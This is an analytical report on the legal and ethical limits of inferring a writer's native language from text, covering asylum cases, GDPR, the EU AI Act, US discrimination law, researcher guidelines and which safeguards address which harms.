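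### Language analysis of asylum seekers

Governments have used language to check asylum seekers' origins since the 1990s. An analyst usually listens to a recorded interview and judges whether the applicant's speech fits the region they say they come from. Unlike NLI, this method examines speech, usually in a language the applicant has spoken since childhood. Its accuracy therefore does not indicate how well software can infer a first language from written English, but its history shows how authorities may use such findings.

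In 2004, a group of linguists published guidelines for language analysis, warning that it can't determine a person's nationality. At most, it can show where someone learned to speak, and language areas often cross borders.

In *MN and KY*, a 2014 UK case, two applicants said they were from Somalia, but reports by the Swedish company Sprakab linked their speech to Kenya. The Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal. It accepted that such reports could be useful, but criticised Sprakab's analysts for also commenting on the applicants' knowledge of their home areas without showing they were qualified to do so.

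Since 2017, Germany's asylum agency has used software to recognise dialects in recorded speech. The software's error rate was roughly 15–20%, according to early figures. A wrong result can contribute to a decision to send someone back to danger.

NLI would be even less reliable on an asylum seeker's written English, because an interpreter or lawyer often writes the statement, so any traces of a first language might not be the applicant's.

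### Chat assistants and non-native English

A chat assistant could silently infer a user's first language and treat them differently because of it. Research on how assistants respond to non-native English has so far shown only that they give slightly better answers to better-written requests. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests in more and less fluent English. They rated the requests on a four-point scale for qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. Each additional point for one of these qualities raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

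Spelling and grammar mistakes in requests to the models mostly didn't carry over into the answers, but weak vocabulary and organisation did. This disadvantages people who use an assistant to make up for poor English. The result doesn't show that the models inferred anyone's first language, because a model can give a worse answer to a badly organised request without inferring anything about the user.

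The less fluent requests were also artificial, because Zhou and colleagues had a language model translate Chinese requests into English of a chosen quality. A test of silent inference would have to compare equally fluent requests that differ only in their traces of a native language such as Korean or Russian.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A single anonymous note may fall outside it. Pseudonymous accounts are harder to exclude now that an AI agent can sometimes identify the owner for a few dollars.

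Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies. It doesn't mention language, and the EU Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on whether an inferred first language counts. Its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 makes it more likely that it would. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests. The declarations appeared online with the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing these names amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them.

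In the later *Meta Platforms* ruling (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company can't escape it by pointing out that its guess was wrong. An uncertain inference can also be sensitive, since in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) the Court treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers wanted the medicines for themselves.

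The step from language to ethnic origin is less certain. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language and ethnic origin as separate grounds of discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a discrimination case, the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. But in *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), it had named a shared language as one of those factors.

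Whether an inferred native language reveals ethnic origin probably depends on the language and the context. Inferring that an identifiable person is a native speaker of Kurdish or Romani very likely does, while inferring Spanish may not. A company that uses the result to sort people by ethnicity would be in a weak legal position whatever the language.

The exceptions include explicit consent and data that a person has "manifestly made public". It is doubtful that posting in English makes public a trait that software extracts from the post. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, similarly says in its guidelines on police facial recognition that publishing a photograph doesn't make public the biometric data that software can derive from it.

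Even if Article 9 doesn't apply, an organisation needs a legal basis for the inference and must meet the GDPR's requirements on accuracy and transparency. The regulation doesn't cover a private person who profiles someone for purely personal reasons.

Police investigations come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680). Article 10 allows the police to process sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary and appropriate safeguards are in place. Strict necessity is easier to argue for one ransom note than for every account on a forum. Article 11 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

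Article 7, which is less well known, requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. By the same principle, if police use NLI on an email, their file should record that a model inferred the sender's native language to be Russian, not that the sender is a Russian speaker.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply the categories. They do not discuss NLI on written text, so the classifications below are inferences from the draft's examples.

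| Use of NLI on written English | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Police profile the author of a threat to find suspects | High-risk, as profiling in a criminal investigation |
| An authority checks an asylum seeker's claimed origin | High-risk, as help in examining an application |
| An employer screens job applicants | High-risk, as recruitment |
| An employer looks for the author of a complaint | Unclear; it may count as monitoring workers |
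| A private person profiles an anonymous critic | Not high-risk |

The Act defines biometric data to include data about behavioural characteristics, which might cover writing style. The draft counts the way a person types as biometric, but excludes categorisation by social media activity. Under the draft, software that sorts texts by their content isn't biometric either, even if the content may reveal political opinions. NLI on a finished text is therefore probably not biometric categorisation, but a system that inferred ethnic origin from typing patterns would be. The Act bans biometric categorisation that attempts to infer race, but the draft would treat inferring ethnic origin as high-risk instead.

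The rules on law enforcement fit better. The draft's examples of high-risk profiling include a system that infers "identity-linked traits" from personal data to single out suspects, and one that monitors online posts and flags possible extremists based partly on their "language use". These systems remain high-risk even if an officer reviews the result, and the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

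The European Commission gives the example of software that analyses an asylum applicant's recorded speech to suggest their country or region of origin. It considers such software high-risk when the authority uses the result in its reasoning about whether the applicant is eligible. The same should apply to software that analyses written text, because the category depends on the system's purpose.

This focus on purpose also creates gaps. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot doesn't normally intend it for criminal profiling. If a police force adopts the chatbot for that purpose, the force may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25, but an officer who asks a single question could easily go unnoticed. The law enforcement category covers contractors acting on behalf of the police, but not a security company that investigates a hacking group on its own initiative.

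The high-risk rules were due to take effect for these uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and employment among the affected areas, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the December 2027 date for the whole list of high-risk uses. Until then, data protection law is the main restraint on the uses in the table.

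### Discrimination and anonymous speech in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race or national origin. Under federal regulations, national origin discrimination includes discrimination against people with the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". Rejecting applicants because software identifies them as native Chinese speakers would therefore probably be illegal. An employer may require good English if the job demands it, but a person's first language doesn't show how good their English is.

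Title VII is less certain to cover discrimination based on a mistaken inference. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, says the law protects people whose national origin an employer gets wrong. Some courts have disagreed, so a Korean applicant mislabelled as Chinese might not be protected.

Software can also disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, for example by giving lower rankings to cover letters with traces of certain languages. Title VII allows claims based on such effects, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these claims low priority. Applicants who find out what the software did can still sue.

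Outside employment, the Supreme Court considered whether language can stand in for race in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), where a prosecutor had excluded Spanish-speaking jurors. The Court allowed the exclusions, but four justices wrote that for some ethnic groups, proficiency in a particular language might sometimes have to be treated as a surrogate for race.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech against the government. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Courts have also protected anonymous speakers in private lawsuits. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court refused to make an internet company identify a critic. It held that a plaintiff must first try to notify the writer and present evidence for the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously.

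These protections apply when someone asks a court to force disclosure. A company that infers a critic's first language from public posts doesn't need a court order, so no judge weighs the critic's interests. The police don't normally need a warrant to read public posts either.

### Guidelines and disclaimers for researchers

In *Responsible Guidelines for Authorship Attribution Tasks in NLP* (2025), Saxena, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose guidelines on privacy and data protection, fairness, transparency, and effects on society. The guidelines assign duties to the people who design, build, manage, test and use a system, and include a questionnaire that the team describes as a way to raise awareness rather than a checklist.

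One question is whether a project needs a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to the people whose data it uses. Others are whether the system's users can correct unfair attributions and whether authorship in the data correlates with traits such as ethnicity.

The team tested the questionnaire on its own earlier research, which linked escort adverts from 41 US cities to find possible human traffickers. Saxena's doctoral thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), includes this case study. The original project masked phone numbers and email addresses, but its published account didn't mention an impact assessment, any analysis of demographic traits, or a way to correct wrong attributions. According to the case study, masking contact details doesn't solve the main privacy problem, because the system's purpose is to recognise people by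 their writing.

The researchers usefully exposed gaps in their own work, but some of their advice is hard to apply to criminal investigations. For example, they suggest letting people opt out of the use of their data, which traffickers would presumably do. The guidelines also don't fit NLI perfectly, because they treat a link between writing style and ethnicity as a source of bias to investigate and reduce, whereas an NLI system is useful only if it finds a closely related link.

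Papers on NLI often include a warning about operational use, as does Uluslu and colleagues' 2025 study of false names and stereotypes. In their May 2026 study of edited essays, Uluslu and colleagues ruled out uses such as forensic linguistics and automated enforcement of academic integrity "without extensive further safeguards", but didn't say what those should be.

The October 2026 paper on prefix scoring contains no such restriction. Uluslu and colleagues acknowledge the risks to people's security and privacy and describe the work as a contribution to research on education, transparency and privacy. The first author is also affiliated with PRODAFT, which links the research to possible users. A disclaimer wouldn't stop anyone from using a published method.

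### Which safeguards address which harms

Investigators have a good argument for using NLI in serious cases. Someone who threatens to poison food or locks a hospital's files may leave little evidence except a text. Analysing it doesn't require a search of anyone's home or private messages. The analysis may also reduce the intrusion that follows, as it did in Kniffka's case, or help to clear a suspect.

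This argument is strongest when there is a serious offence, a short list of suspects and another way to check the result. It gives little support for labelling every user of a forum in case one of them commits a crime.

The table shows how far three common safeguards would protect the people most at risk.

| Harm | Warrant | Known error rate | Use as a lead only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government traces a dissident | No help | No help | No help |
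| An employer traces a whistleblower | No help | No help | No help |
| Police suspect an innocent person | Limits searches | Helps | Prevents conviction on this evidence, but not surveillance |
| An authority disbelieves an asylum seeker | No help | Helps | Helps if there is other evidence |
| An employer rejects a job applicant | No help | No help | No help |

To get a warrant, the police must justify a search to a judge, who can ask how likely the inference is to be right. On a large forum, most of the people flagged may not speak the language the software infers. But the police can run the software on public posts before they ask for a warrant, and employers and foreign governments don't need one.

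Published error rates mainly protect people whose first language the software misidentifies. They don't help a dissident whose first language it identifies correctly, and more accurate software would put that person in greater danger. Even for innocent suspects, an error rate helps only if it was measured on texts similar to the one under investigation and the decision-makers understand it.

Using NLI only to generate leads keeps weak evidence out of court, but it does not protect an employee whose manager never intended to go to court. A recruiter could also call the result only a lead and still leave the applicant off the shortlist.

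Whistleblowers and job applicants therefore need rules that prohibit using the inference to identify or discriminate against them. Discrimination law provides such a rule for applicants. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires organisations that receive a report to keep the author's identity confidential, including any information from which someone could deduce it. It also protects people who report anonymously from retaliation if someone later identifies them. These rules are difficult to enforce because victims cannot tell that someone has queried a chatbot about their writing. Requiring organisations to log such queries would help regulators and courts investigate.

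Domestic laws are unlikely to stop a government that hunts its critics abroad, so exiled dissidents have to rely mostly on their own precautions, such as paraphrasing their writing with software and leaving out personal details.
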